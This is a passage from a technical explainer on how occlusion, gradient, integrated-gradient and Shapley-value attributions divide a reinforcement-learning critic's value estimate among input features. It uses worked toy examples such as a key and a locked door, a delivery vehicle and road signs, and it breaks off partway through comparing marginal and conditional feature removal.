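# Shapley-value and gradient attributions of reinforcement-learning value functions

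## What does a value function estimate, and what is an attribution of it?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Many agents have a value function, typically a neural network that takes in the agent's current situation and outputs a single number estimating the total reward to expect from then on. Attribution methods divide that number among the parts of the input. For example, they might show that a delivery vehicle's estimate is high mainly because its destination is near. Researchers developed most of these methods for supervised models such as image classifiers. Applying them to value functions is less straightforward because a value function's predictions depend on the agent's own future actions.

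### Return, value and advantage

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the setting as a loop between an agent and its environment. At each step, the agent is in a state s and chooses an action a. The environment then produces a new observation, and a reward function assigns a number r to the step. The agent chooses actions according to its policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Most attribution theory also assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment (a Markov decision process). This is true in a board game, but only roughly true when the agent observes a frame from a video game.

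A single reward is a poor guide to action, since a move may cost something now and pay off later. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. Three functions follow from it, with E for "expected value":

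- The value function, V(s) = E[G | s], is the return to expect from state s if the agent follows its policy.
- The action value, Q(s,a) = E[G | s, a], is the return to expect if the agent first takes action a and follows its policy afterwards.
- The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better action a is than the policy's average choice in that state.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses a grid small enough to work these quantities out by hand. The agent starts two squares south of the goal, each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and γ is 1. Walking straight north gives −1 and then −1 + 10, so V at the start is 8 under the best policy. One square closer to the goal, V is 9. Stepping sideways first and then walking north takes one extra move, so the sideways step has a Q of 7 and an advantage of −1.

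In larger problems, V and A can differ greatly in scale. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) trained an agent on the Atari game Seaquest and found an average state value of about 15, while the gap between the best and second-best actions averaged roughly 0.04. An attribution of Q in such a game is almost entirely an explanation of why the state is good. To explain why one action beats another, it is better to attribute the advantage or the difference between two Q-values.

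### Where the estimates come from

The true expectations are out of reach in any interesting environment, so the agent learns an approximation. It could wait until an episode ends and compare each prediction with the return that actually followed. Temporal-difference learning, the usual method, does not wait: as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (2020) puts it, the method works from changes between successive predictions and not from the error against the final outcome. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm computes the error

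δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and moves V(s) a small fraction of the way towards closing it. Suppose that in the grid above the current estimate is 6 for the starting square and 9 for the next. The step north costs 1, so δ = −1 + 9 − 6 = 2, and with a step size of 0.1 the estimate for the starting square rises to 6.2. Nothing in this update checks whether 9 was right. If it was too high, the mistake travels back to the starting square along with the information. A learned V is thus a fallible estimate built partly out of other estimates, and an attribution explains the estimate, right or wrong.

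How the agent uses its estimates depends on its design. A Q-learning agent learns Q directly by updating its estimates toward the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. It takes the action with the highest Q, except for some random moves during training to explore. Because the estimates are noisy, the largest one tends to be too high, so Wang and colleagues trained with a corrected target.

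Actor-critic agents split the job. The critic, in the description given by *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning* (2015), estimates value under the current policy, and the actor searches for a better policy with the help of those estimates. The critic's error δ is the training signal. When a step turns out better than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes the action just taken more probable; when it turns out worse, less probable. Once training is over, the actor alone chooses, and in the standard design one could delete the critic's output without changing a single move. (Agents that plan ahead are an exception, since many of them use value estimates to compare plans.)

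The actor and critic often share layers of a single network. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) uses agents whose actor and critic share every layer except the last. The last layer has one unit for each available action, which together give the policy, and one more unit for the value estimate.

An attribution of Q in a Q-learning agent breaks down the number that determines the agent's next action. An actor-critic agent usually doesn't use V when choosing an action, so an attribution of V breaks down a number that shaped the actor during training.

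### What can serve as a feature

An attribution needs a list of things to receive the shares, and the mathematics does not determine what they are. The simplest case is a state that is already a short list of numbers. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, call these numbers state features and give the velocity of an autonomous vehicle as an example. In their 2023 grid, the features are the agent's x and y coordinates. In tic-tac-toe, they are the nine squares, each with the value X, O or empty.

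Images are harder because a single pixel means very little. Greydanus and colleagues fed their agents frames of 80 by 80 pixels, or 6,400 features. They scored only one location in every five-by-five block of pixels and removed information from a whole neighbourhood at a time. One can go further and group the pixels into objects, such as a ball or a paddle, given a method for finding them. Their agents' networks also have a memory of earlier frames, so the value estimate depends on more than the current frame, and a map of that frame leaves out the memory's contribution.

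An attribution can also use features other than the network's inputs. The layers above any hidden layer compute a function of its activations, so the units of that layer can serve as features instead of pixels, provided someone can work out what the units respond to. When an agent assigns a value to a whole plan, the steps of the plan are natural features.

The choice of features affects how easily a reader can understand the attribution. Shares for "distance" and "fuel" can be read directly as an explanation, while 6,400 pixel scores still need interpreting.

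### Attribution, baseline and completeness

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the definition that most later work follows. An attribution of a model's output at an input x, relative to a baseline x′, is a list of numbers, one per feature, each giving that feature's contribution to the output. The paper justifies the baseline by arguing that when people blame something for an outcome, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. The baseline represents that absence.

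Take a critic for a delivery vehicle that happens to be linear:

V = 10 − 0.5 × distance + 0.1 × fuel.

Over all the states the vehicle visits, the distance to the destination averages 14 kilometres and the fuel averages 20 litres, so the average value is 10 − 7 + 2 = 5. In the current state, the distance is 6 kilometres and the fuel is 10 litres, so V is 10 − 3 + 1 = 8. For a linear model with independent features, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives each feature an attribution equal to its weight times the difference between its current value and its average. Distance gets −0.5 × (6 − 14) = +4 and fuel gets 0.1 × (10 − 20) = −1. The current value of 8 is therefore the average of 5, plus 4 because the destination is closer than average, minus 1 because the fuel is lower than average.

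More fuel raises the critic's estimate, V, everywhere in this model. Fuel's share is −1 because the vehicle has less fuel than usual.

Completeness is the property that the shares add up to the output minus its baseline value, here 4 − 1 = 8 − 5. Game theorists call it efficiency. The baseline may be one input or an average over many, and *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) states the property for both. Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check and think it matters most when people use a model's score as a quantity (their example is an insurance premium), not just to pick the top label. A value estimate is also a quantity in this sense.

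The shares depend on the baseline, even when the state and the critic stay the same. If the baseline is instead a vehicle at the same distance with 40 litres in the tank, its value is 11. Distance then gets 0 and fuel gets −3, which again gives 11 − 3 = 8. Both attributions are correct, but the first explains why the estimate is 8 rather than the usual 5, and the second explains why it is 8 rather than the 11 it would be with 40 litres.

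Image classifiers have a customary baseline, which *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes as an uninformative input, such as a black image, that the model scores near zero. This seems unlikely to carry over to value functions, where zero need not be neutral. In the tic-tac-toe example from the 2023 paper by Beechey and colleagues, the agent faces a perfect opponent and receives −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so zero is the highest value it can achieve. The average over the states the agent visits is easier to defend as a baseline, but it makes every attribution depend on how often the agent visits each state.

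Completeness fixes only the total, so shares of +2 and +1 would also satisfy it because they add up to 3. The linear example is easy to split because each feature contributes the same amount whatever the other one is. But suppose a state is worth 10 if the agent both holds a key and stands at the locked door, and 0 otherwise. Completeness doesn't determine how much of the 10 to attribute to the key. Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley value satisfies completeness and two further conditions. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof assumes a rule for what the model would output given only some of the features. Different rules give different Shapley values.

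These attributions are meant to explain why an agent's value function rates a given state highly. They concern the estimate, and what they imply for the agent's behaviour or results is a separate question. In the Shapley attributions covered here, the players are features, and the quantity divided among them is a single prediction by one agent's value function. Shapley values are also used in multi-agent reinforcement learning to divide a team's reward among its agents. Murphy's overview lists them only for that use, in its chapter on multi-agent learning.

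### A short history

Gradient maps came first. In a 2015 paper, published at a conference in 2016, Wang and colleagues coloured the pixels of the driving game Enduro by how strongly the value and advantage outputs responded to small changes in them. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues published integrated gradients, which sum the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, and Lundberg and Lee published SHAP, a family of methods for applying Shapley values to the outputs of any model. Neither paper dealt with reinforcement learning. Greydanus and colleagues were dissatisfied with the quality of gradient maps, so in work released in 2017 and published in 2018 they blurred small regions of the screen and recorded how much the critic's estimate changed. Around 2020 engineers began to run the SHAP software on trained agents, mostly on policies and in a few cases on value functions.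 In 2023 Beechey and colleagues objected that nobody had worked out what the resulting numbers meant for an agent, and offered a theory, which their 2025 paper extends to explain behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the amount of computation required, which grows exponentially with the number of features, and *ReShap* (2026) applies the same theory to policies.

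## How do occlusion, gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values divide a value estimate?

The key and the locked door make a useful test case because all of the value comes from a combination. Let k be 1 if the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, let d be 1 if it stands at the door and 0 otherwise, and suppose that the critic has learned

V = 10kd.

The state to explain is (k, d) = (1, 1), where V is 10, and the baseline is (0, 0), where V is 0. In the formulas below, x_i and x′_i are the values of feature i in the state x and the baseline x′. Removing a feature means setting it to its baseline value, the simplest of several conventions.

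### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature, leaves the rest of the state alone and records how far the estimate falls:

φ_i = V(x) − V(x with x_i replaced by x′_i).

With n features, occlusion takes n + 1 evaluations of the critic and no access to its internals. Removing either the key or the door lowers V from 10 to 0, so each scores 10. The scores add up to 20, twice the value being explained. Each score correctly measures how much the estimate would fall if that one feature were removed, but the scores aren't shares of the estimate.

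Now change the environment so that either of two keys, a and b, opens the door:

V = 10(a + b − ab).

The value is 10 if the agent holds one key or both, and 0 if it holds neither. When the agent holds both, removing one leaves the other, so occlusion gives each key a score of 0. A reader of those scores would conclude that the keys don't matter, although the state is worth nothing without them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, describe both errors as a common pitfall of removing features one at a time, since the change can be too large if the feature works together with others, or too small if it duplicates them. Duplication is probably common in game frames, where neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, which is one reason to blur a patch of the screen, as Greydanus and colleagues did, rather than a single pixel.

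### Gradients and gradient times input

The gradient ∂V/∂x_i is the rate at which the estimate changes when feature i moves slightly from its current value. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every feature, so this method needs far less computation than the others when there are thousands of pixels.

For the delivery vehicle's critic, V = 10 − 0.5 × distance + 0.1 × fuel, the gradient is −0.5 per kilometre and 0.1 per litre in every state. It measures how sensitive the estimate is to each input, not how much the current distance contributes to the estimate. Its size also depends on the units, so the distance gradient becomes −0.0005 if distance is measured in metres.

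Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value removes the dependence on units. Sundararajan and colleagues, in their 2017 paper, call this product a reasonable starting point, because people who debug linear models routinely look at coefficients times feature values. But gradient times input has a hidden baseline of zero. For the vehicle at 6 kilometres with 10 litres it gives distance −3 and fuel +1, the opposite signs to the +4 and −1 that came from comparing the vehicle with its average state. The comparison here is with a vehicle that has reached its destination with an empty tank, whose value is 10. The general form makes the baseline explicit:

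φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∂V/∂x_i, with the gradient taken at x.

These scores always satisfy completeness on a linear critic, but not on the key-and-door critic. There, the gradient is 10d for the key and 10k for the door. Both equal 10 when the agent holds the key at the door, so the scores are 10 and 10. With two keys, the gradient for a is 10(1 − b), which is 0 because the agent already holds b. The same is true for b, so the scores are 0 and 0. In both cases the scores match occlusion exactly, because each critic is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed.

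Multiplying each input's gradient by its change can give the wrong total, whichever baseline is used. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) considers a firm whose spending is the amount it buys times the price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90, an increase of 86. Multiplying the gradients at the final point by these changes gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

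A gradient can also be zero for a feature that matters. Take f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of 0, yet the gradient is 0. This flattening is called saturation, and *Gradients of Counterfactuals* found it throughout a large image classifier. As each picture was brightened from black to its actual level, the classifier's score for most pictures had levelled off by a fifth of full brightness. In a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera", the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those regions raised the score slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966.

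It seems quite possible that a critic's output also goes flat, for instance in states where the agent has almost won. A critic's output is not a probability, but the same experiments found saturation even in the classifier's intermediate layers and in its scores before the last step squashes them between 0 and 1.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid the problem by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the state. A straight line connects the two, with t running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the state, and

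IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂V/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The attribution is the feature's change times its average gradient along the line. In the key-and-door example, k and d both equal t along the line, so the gradient for the key is 10t, which averages 5 as t goes from 0 to 1. The door also gets 5. With two keys, the gradient for each is 10(1 − t), which also averages 5. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives 1, the whole rise in the output.

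Gradient scores and integrated gradients can differ greatly in a real network. In a 2016 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues, a language model predicts "than" after "the shareholders claimed more" with a probability of 0.53. The gradient score for "more" is −0.0009, but its integrated gradient is 0.66, by far the largest of the four words.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(t) = V(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the critic's estimate at each point of the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

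g′(t) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂V/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is V(x) − V(x′), on the left and the sum of the IG_i, one term per feature, on the right. For the key and the door, g(t) = 10t², so g′(t) = 20t, with 10t from each. The integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is 10.

The same argument works for any smooth path, not only a straight line, as Sun and Sundararajan prove, but the gradient must exist almost everywhere along the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, point out that integrated gradients are undefined for max(a, b) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), because a and b are tied along the entire line and a maximum has no gradient at a tie. A value defined as the maximum over several action values also has such ties, though a path should rarely run exactly along one.

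In practice a program replaces the integral with a Riemann sum, an average over m evenly spaced points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ_j ∂V/∂x_i (x′ + (j/m)(x − x′)), for j = 1, …, m.

For the key this comes to 5 + 5/m, so 10 steps give 5.5, 20 steps give 5.25 and 100 steps give 5.05. Completeness provides a check, since with 20 steps the two attributions add up to 10.5 instead of 10. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5 per cent, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise adding steps whenever the total is off, but a correct total only shows that the numerical integration worked.

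### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to divide a payoff among players who can form coalitions. When it is used to explain a critic, the players are the features, and the characteristic function w(C) is the critic's estimate with the features in C at their actual values and the others at baseline. For the key and the door, w is 10 for both together and 0 for either one alone or the empty set.

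Imagine the features arriving one at a time. Each receives the change in w that its arrival causes, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all n! possible orders:

φ_i = (1/n!) × Σ_O [w(B ∪ {i}) − w(B)],

where O runs over the orders and B is the set of features that come before i in O. If the key arrives first it adds nothing and the door then adds 10. If the door arrives first, the key adds 10. Each gets 10 in one order and 0 in the other, an average of 5. With two keys the first arrival adds 10 and the second adds nothing, so each again gets 5.

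Many orders put the same features before i, and grouping them gives an equivalent formula over subsets:

φ_i = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [w(C ∪ {i}) − w(C)],

where C runs over all sets of features that leave out i, and |C| is the number of features in C. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. There are |C|! ways to arrange the features ahead of i and (n − |C| − 1)! ways to arrange those behind it. Occlusion corresponds to a single term of this sum, the one where C holds every other feature, so it measures only what a feature adds when it comes last.

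Beechey and colleagues illustrate Shapley values with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. A vote needs a simple majority, so any two parties can pass it together but none can alone. Each party's Shapley value is 1/3 because the small party's votes change the result as often as either large party's.

Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four axioms, given w:

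- Efficiency: the attributions add up to w(all features) − w(no features).
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two games, each feature's attribution is the same weighted sum of its attributions in the two.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them get equal attributions.
- Nullity: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets 0.

Two simpler ways of dividing the total each violate one axiom. An equal split among all features satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it gives a share to features that don't affect the critic's output. Adding features in one fixed order, say the key always before the door, satisfies every axiom except symmetry and gives all 10 points to the door. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses a fixed order of this kind to show a gap in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness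 proof. The proof's three conditions leave out symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee took to be redundant, and the fixed order meets all three. The uniqueness result holds once symmetry is added back.

Linearity is especially useful for value functions. Suppose an agent's reward is the sum of a reward for speed and a penalty for fuel, and separate critics estimate the two returns. Each feature's attribution for the total estimate is then the sum of its attributions for the two separate estimates. Likewise, its attribution for Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) is its attribution for Q(s,a) minus its attribution for Q(s,b), provided both use the same features and baseline.

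Computing the Shapley value exactly for n features requires evaluating 2ⁿ sets of features, so with more than a couple of dozen features, people rely on sampling or a learned approximation.

### Two descendants of one rule

Both methods come from economics research on sharing costs. Several departments of a firm each demand some amount of a service, a function gives the total cost of meeting all the demands, and the firm has to divide that cost among the departments. Attribution is the same problem with feature values in place of the demands and the model's output in place of the cost. Integrated gradients correspond to a rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. The Shapley value with a baseline corresponds to the Shapley-Shubik rule, from 1971.

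Attribution problems don't quite match cost-sharing problems. In cost sharing, the baseline is zero demand and costs only rise with demand, whereas a value estimate can have any baseline and can fall as a feature increases. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that, if the derivatives are bounded and the attribution method satisfies linearity and ignores the features' units and zero points, one can rewrite an attribution problem as the difference between two cost-sharing problems. Uniqueness theorems from economics then apply to attribution as well.

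Integrated gradients satisfy versions of all four Shapley axioms, stated for V rather than w. The attributions are complete and linear, a feature that V does not depend on gets 0, and two features get equal attributions if swapping them never changes V and they have equal values in both the state and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues add implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. Any other single path between baseline and state also gives a complete and linear attribution, but they prove that only the straight line always satisfies symmetry.

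Two different methods can both satisfy the four axioms because Shapley's uniqueness theorem applies only to players who are either present or absent. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy the axioms once a feature can be partly present.

A critic in which the effect of one feature grows with its square shows the difference:

V = 10a²b,

again with baseline (0, 0) and state (1, 1). Its Shapley values are 5 and 5, because V is 0 until both features are present. Along the straight line the gradient for a is 20t² and the gradient for b is 10t². Their averages are 6.67 and 3.33.

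| Method | V = 10kd (both needed) | V = 10(a + b − ab) (either suffices) | V = 10a²b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 |
| Gradient times input | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 20 and 10 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 6.67 and 3.33 |
| Shapley value | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

The baseline and the state can be drawn as opposite corners of a square, or of an n-dimensional cube if there are n features. Each Shapley order follows the edges from one corner to the other, switching one feature fully on before changing the next, while integrated gradients follow the diagonal. Sun and Sundararajan connect the two methods by cutting each feature into small pieces and computing the Shapley value with the pieces as players, so that the routes become random staircases. With one piece per feature, a gets 5 of the 10 points. With two pieces it gets 5.83, and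 with ten it gets 6.5. As the pieces shrink, the staircases approach the diagonal and a's share approaches the 6.67 it gets from integrated gradients.

They also prove that the two methods agree for every state and baseline exactly when V is a sum of any functions of single features and products in which no feature is raised to a power above 1. For example, 10kd and 10(a + b − ab) qualify, but 10a²b does not. A trained neural network will hardly ever qualify, so the two methods should be expected to differ on a real critic, though the theorem doesn't show by how much.

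Integrated gradients and Shapley values share axioms, and one further condition singles out each method. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and Najmi use proportionality. Suppose a vehicle has two fuel tanks holding 5 litres and 1 litre, V is the cube of the total, and the baseline is two empty tanks. V is then 216. Because V depends only on the total, proportionality requires a 5 to 1 split, so integrated gradients assigns 180 to the first tank and 36 to the second. The Shapley values are 170 and 46.

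Demand monotonicity sets the Shapley value with a baseline apart. It requires that if more of a feature never lowers V, raising that feature never lowers its own attribution. Integrated gradients can violate this. Suppose V is the smaller of an agent's food and water, and the baseline is none of either. With 1 unit of food and 3 of water, V is 1, and integrated gradients attribute all of it to the food. Raising the food to 4 units raises V to 3, but integrated gradients now attribute all of it to the water, so the food's attribution falls from 1 to 0. The Shapley values rise from 0.5 each to 1.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice of method here as somewhat subjective. I think that's fair, but the choice has consequences. Integrated gradients are useful for finding the feature that currently limits the estimate, but their attributions can jump abruptly when a different feature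 becomes the limiting one.

### Splitting a joint effect

All these differences come from how the methods divide credit for joint effects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make joint effects precise by writing V, given a baseline, as a constant plus effects of particular sets of features, where a set's effect is zero whenever any of its members is at baseline. Each V has exactly one such decomposition. The critic 10kd has a single joint effect of 10 and no individual effects. The two-key critic has an individual effect of 10 for each key and a joint effect of −10, which corrects for counting the same open door twice.

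The Shapley value gives each feature its individual effect and divides every joint effect equally among the features involved, so each of the two keys gets 10 − 5 = 5. Integrated gradients divide a joint effect according to its mathematical form. When the effect is a product of powers, each feature's share is proportional to its exponent, so in 10a²b, a gets two thirds and b gets one third. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this more equitable. In their example, a¹⁰⁰b, the Shapley value gives each feature half of the effect, while integrated gradients give 100/101 of it to a.

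Whether it is more equitable seems to depend on the features. If a is a distance or a speed, the exponent describes how the critic responds to real intermediate states. But if a records whether the agent has a key, it is always 0 or 1, so a² equals a. The critics 10a²b and 10ab then agree in every state the agent can reach, yet integrated gradients give a and b 6.67 and 3.33 under the first critic and 5 each under the second. The difference comes entirely from the critics' outputs for impossible inputs, such as half a key. Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because the two functions do differ at those inputs.

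Neither convention shows how features interact. The key-and-door critic and the two-key critic both get scores of 5 and 5, although losing one item removes the whole estimate in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* lists this as a limit of the problem itself, which no method that scores features individually can avoid. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. Such disagreements are common. The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

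Newer variants of integrated gradients add further conventions. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) divide each small change in the output along the path using weights that depend on the squared gradients. A "temperature" setting controls how strongly the weights favour the largest squared gradient. On image classifiers, their attributions were on average about 47 times as stable under small changes to the input as those of the next-best method. The attributions still add up to the correct total, but for 10a²b the split between a and b ranges from 5 and 5 at a very high temperature to nearly 10 and 0 at a very low one. The weights are also never zero, so a feature that the critic ignores can receive a share. The method isn't linear either, so rescaling the rewards can change each feature's share, and the scale of rewards is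 often arbitrary. At a temperature of 3, which Myana and colleagues found effective for several classifiers, a gets about 98 per cent of 10a²b, but only about 60 per cent if every reward is divided by ten.

Shapley interaction values report joint effects separately instead of dividing them among single features. For two features, the interaction is w(both) − w(first alone) − w(second alone) + w(neither). This is +10 for the key and the door and −10 for the two keys, so the sign distinguishes features that complement each other from features that duplicate each other. The Shapley-Taylor index, one of several versions that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare, gives 0 for the key, 0 for the door and 10 for the pair. In the two-key case, it gives 10 for each key and −10 for the pair. Both sets of scores add up to the value of 10. With more than two features, the index divides the joint effect of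 any three equally among the three pairs they form, so it still needs a convention for dividing joint effects. Integrated Hessians, a gradient-based counterpart that uses second derivatives, gives 5 for the key-door pair and 2.5 for each feature alone, even though neither has any effect alone. The number of scores also grows quickly with the number of features. The 6,400 pixels of an Atari frame form more than 20 million pairs.

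## What does it mean for a critic not to know a feature?

Computing the Shapley value requires w(C), the critic's estimate with only the features in C available, for every possible set C. A trained critic accepts only complete states, so V(s) gives w for the full set of features but not for the other 2ⁿ − 1 sets. A network with an input for fuel must receive a number there and cannot be given "fuel unknown". Whoever computes the attribution must therefore choose a value for each missing feature, or a rule for generating one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this rule as often the most consequential modelling choice in a Shapley attribution.

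### Fixed replacement values

The key-and-door calculations copied the missing values from a single baseline state x′:

w(C) = V(s_C, x′_C̄),

where s_C stands for the current values of the features in C, and x′_C̄ for the baseline values of all the others. The baseline there was zero, which is also common in gradient software and for the units of hidden layers. Other choices are the average state or, for images, a blurred copy of the frame.

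None of these values means "unknown" to a critic. If a feature is the distance to the destination, zero means that the vehicle has arrived, and the critic probably assigns that state its highest value. If a feature is an arrow pointing left or right, the average of the two does not represent a valid arrow. A special number could be reserved for missing features, but Beechey and colleagues object in their 2025 paper that nothing would lead an agent to interpret it that way unless its training included it.

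A fixed baseline also creates odd mixtures of actual and baseline values. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that when the baseline is a black image, the Shapley value needs the model's output for pictures with some pixels black and the rest intact. These are less realistic than the dimmed versions of the picture that integrated gradients pass through.

A fixed baseline has the advantage that it can match a particular question. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of an applicant refused a loan. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets an attribution of 0, and the whole difference goes to things the applicant could change. But often no single state is an obvious comparison, and then it is natural to use many.

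### Marginal and conditional removal

The obvious source of replacement values for a value function is the agent's own experience. Let p(s) be the steady-state distribution, or how often an agent following its policy is in each state s.

Marginal removal draws the missing values regardless of the known ones:

w(C) = E[V(s_C, S′_C̄)] = Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s_C, s′_C̄).

Here S′ is a random state drawn from p. In practice, a program picks a state that the agent has visited, overwrites the features in C with their current values, runs the critic on the result and averages the outputs over many picks. This gives the same attributions as computing Shapley values with each picked state as a fixed baseline and then averaging them.

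Each draw takes all the missing values from one visited state, so they fit each other but may not fit the known values. Some methods instead draw each missing feature separately, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can change even the sum of the attributions. Suppose an agent spends half its time at the door with the key and half its time away from the door without it. Drawing whole states gives an average of 5 for V = 10kd. Drawing the key and the door separately gives 2.5, because only a quarter of the draws then put the agent at the door with the key. When the agent is actually at the door with the key, V is 10, so the attributions add up to 5 with whole states and 7.5 with separate draws.

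Conditional removal draws only from visited states that match the known values:

w(C) = E[V(S) | S_C = s_C] = Σ_s′ p(s′ | s_C) V(s′).

The program averages the critic's output over the visited states that share the current values of the features in C, so it never runs the critic on a state that the agent could not be in.

Beechey and colleagues prove that the conditional w(C) is the best guess at the critic's estimate from the known features, if "best" means the smallest mean squared error. To see why, take all the states that share the values s_C and let m be the average of V over them. For any guess g,

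E[(V − g)²] = E[(V − m)²] + (m − g)².

There is no cross term because V − m averages to zero. The guess g affects only the last term, which is zero when g = m, and m is the conditional w(C). If the critic is perfectly accurate, m is also the agent's average return from states with those known values.

The two rules give the same w when the features are independent, since the known values then carry no information about the missing ones. Independent features should be rare in reinforcement learning. A policy usually takes the agent along similar routes, so its position, speed and remaining fuel tend to be correlated.

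### Retraining with missing features

One could avoid inventing values for unknown features by training a separate critic on each subset of the features, which requires 1,024 critics for ten features. Beechey and colleagues (2023) trace this approach to 2009 work on supervised models and call it infeasible when there are many features.

Retraining a whole agent on only some of the features raises another difficulty, which the 2025 paper discusses for policies. The agent may never settle on a stable policy. If it does, it has solved a different problem from the original agent, and comparing the two may reveal nothing about how the original works.

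A version that needs less compute trains one network with some of its inputs masked at random, so that it learns to handle missing features. According to Beechey and colleagues, Wäldchen and co-workers did this in 2022 for both the policy and the value function, but limited the number of masked features to keep the training stable. Such a limit can hide a feature's importance. If any of three keys opens a door and the training never masks more than two, it never includes the case where no key is available and the value drops.

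### The road signs

Beechey and colleagues illustrate conditional removal with a vehicle that navigates by road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. The vehicle turns right and reaches a second junction, where the sign points left and gives 2 miles. It turns left and arrives. The rewards are the same as in the earlier grid, so the state (right, 10) is worth 8 and the state (left, 2) is worth 9. The vehicle visits each state once per journey, so the average value is 8.5.

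Under conditional removal, w is 8.5 in the first state when neither feature is known. The right-pointing arrow identifies the first junction, so revealing it lowers w to 8, and revealing the distance afterwards changes nothing. The distance of 10 miles also identifies the first junction, so if it is revealed first, it lowers w by 0.5 and the arrow then changes nothing. Each feature's attribution is the average of −0.5 and 0, which is −0.25. In the second state, each feature gets +0.25.

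The attribution to distance is intuitive because the estimate is lower when the vehicle is far from its destination. According to Beechey and colleagues, the arrow receives an equal share because the vehicle sees a right-pointing sign only when it is far away, so the arrow indirectly indicates the distance.

Now suppose the critic uses only the distance. It still outputs 8 and 9 in the two states, so conditional removal still gives −0.25 to each feature. Marginal removal gives a different answer. If only the arrow is known, marginal removal sets the distance to 10 miles half the time and 2 miles half the time, so w stays at 8.5.

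| Known features in the state (right, 10) | Conditional w | Marginal w, if the critic reads only distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Direction | 8 | 8.5 |
| Distance | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |
| **Attribution to direction** | −0.25 | 0 |
| **Attribution to distance** | −0.25 | −0.5 |

Marginal removal correctly reports that this critic doesn't use the arrow. But to do so, it needs the critic's output for a sign that points right at 2 miles and, when only the distance is known, for a sign that points left at 10 miles. Neither sign exists. Write u for the critic's output at (right, 2) and v for its output at (left, 10). The marginal attributions in the first state are then

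- direction: −0.25 + (u − v)/4
- distance: −0.25 − (u − v)/4

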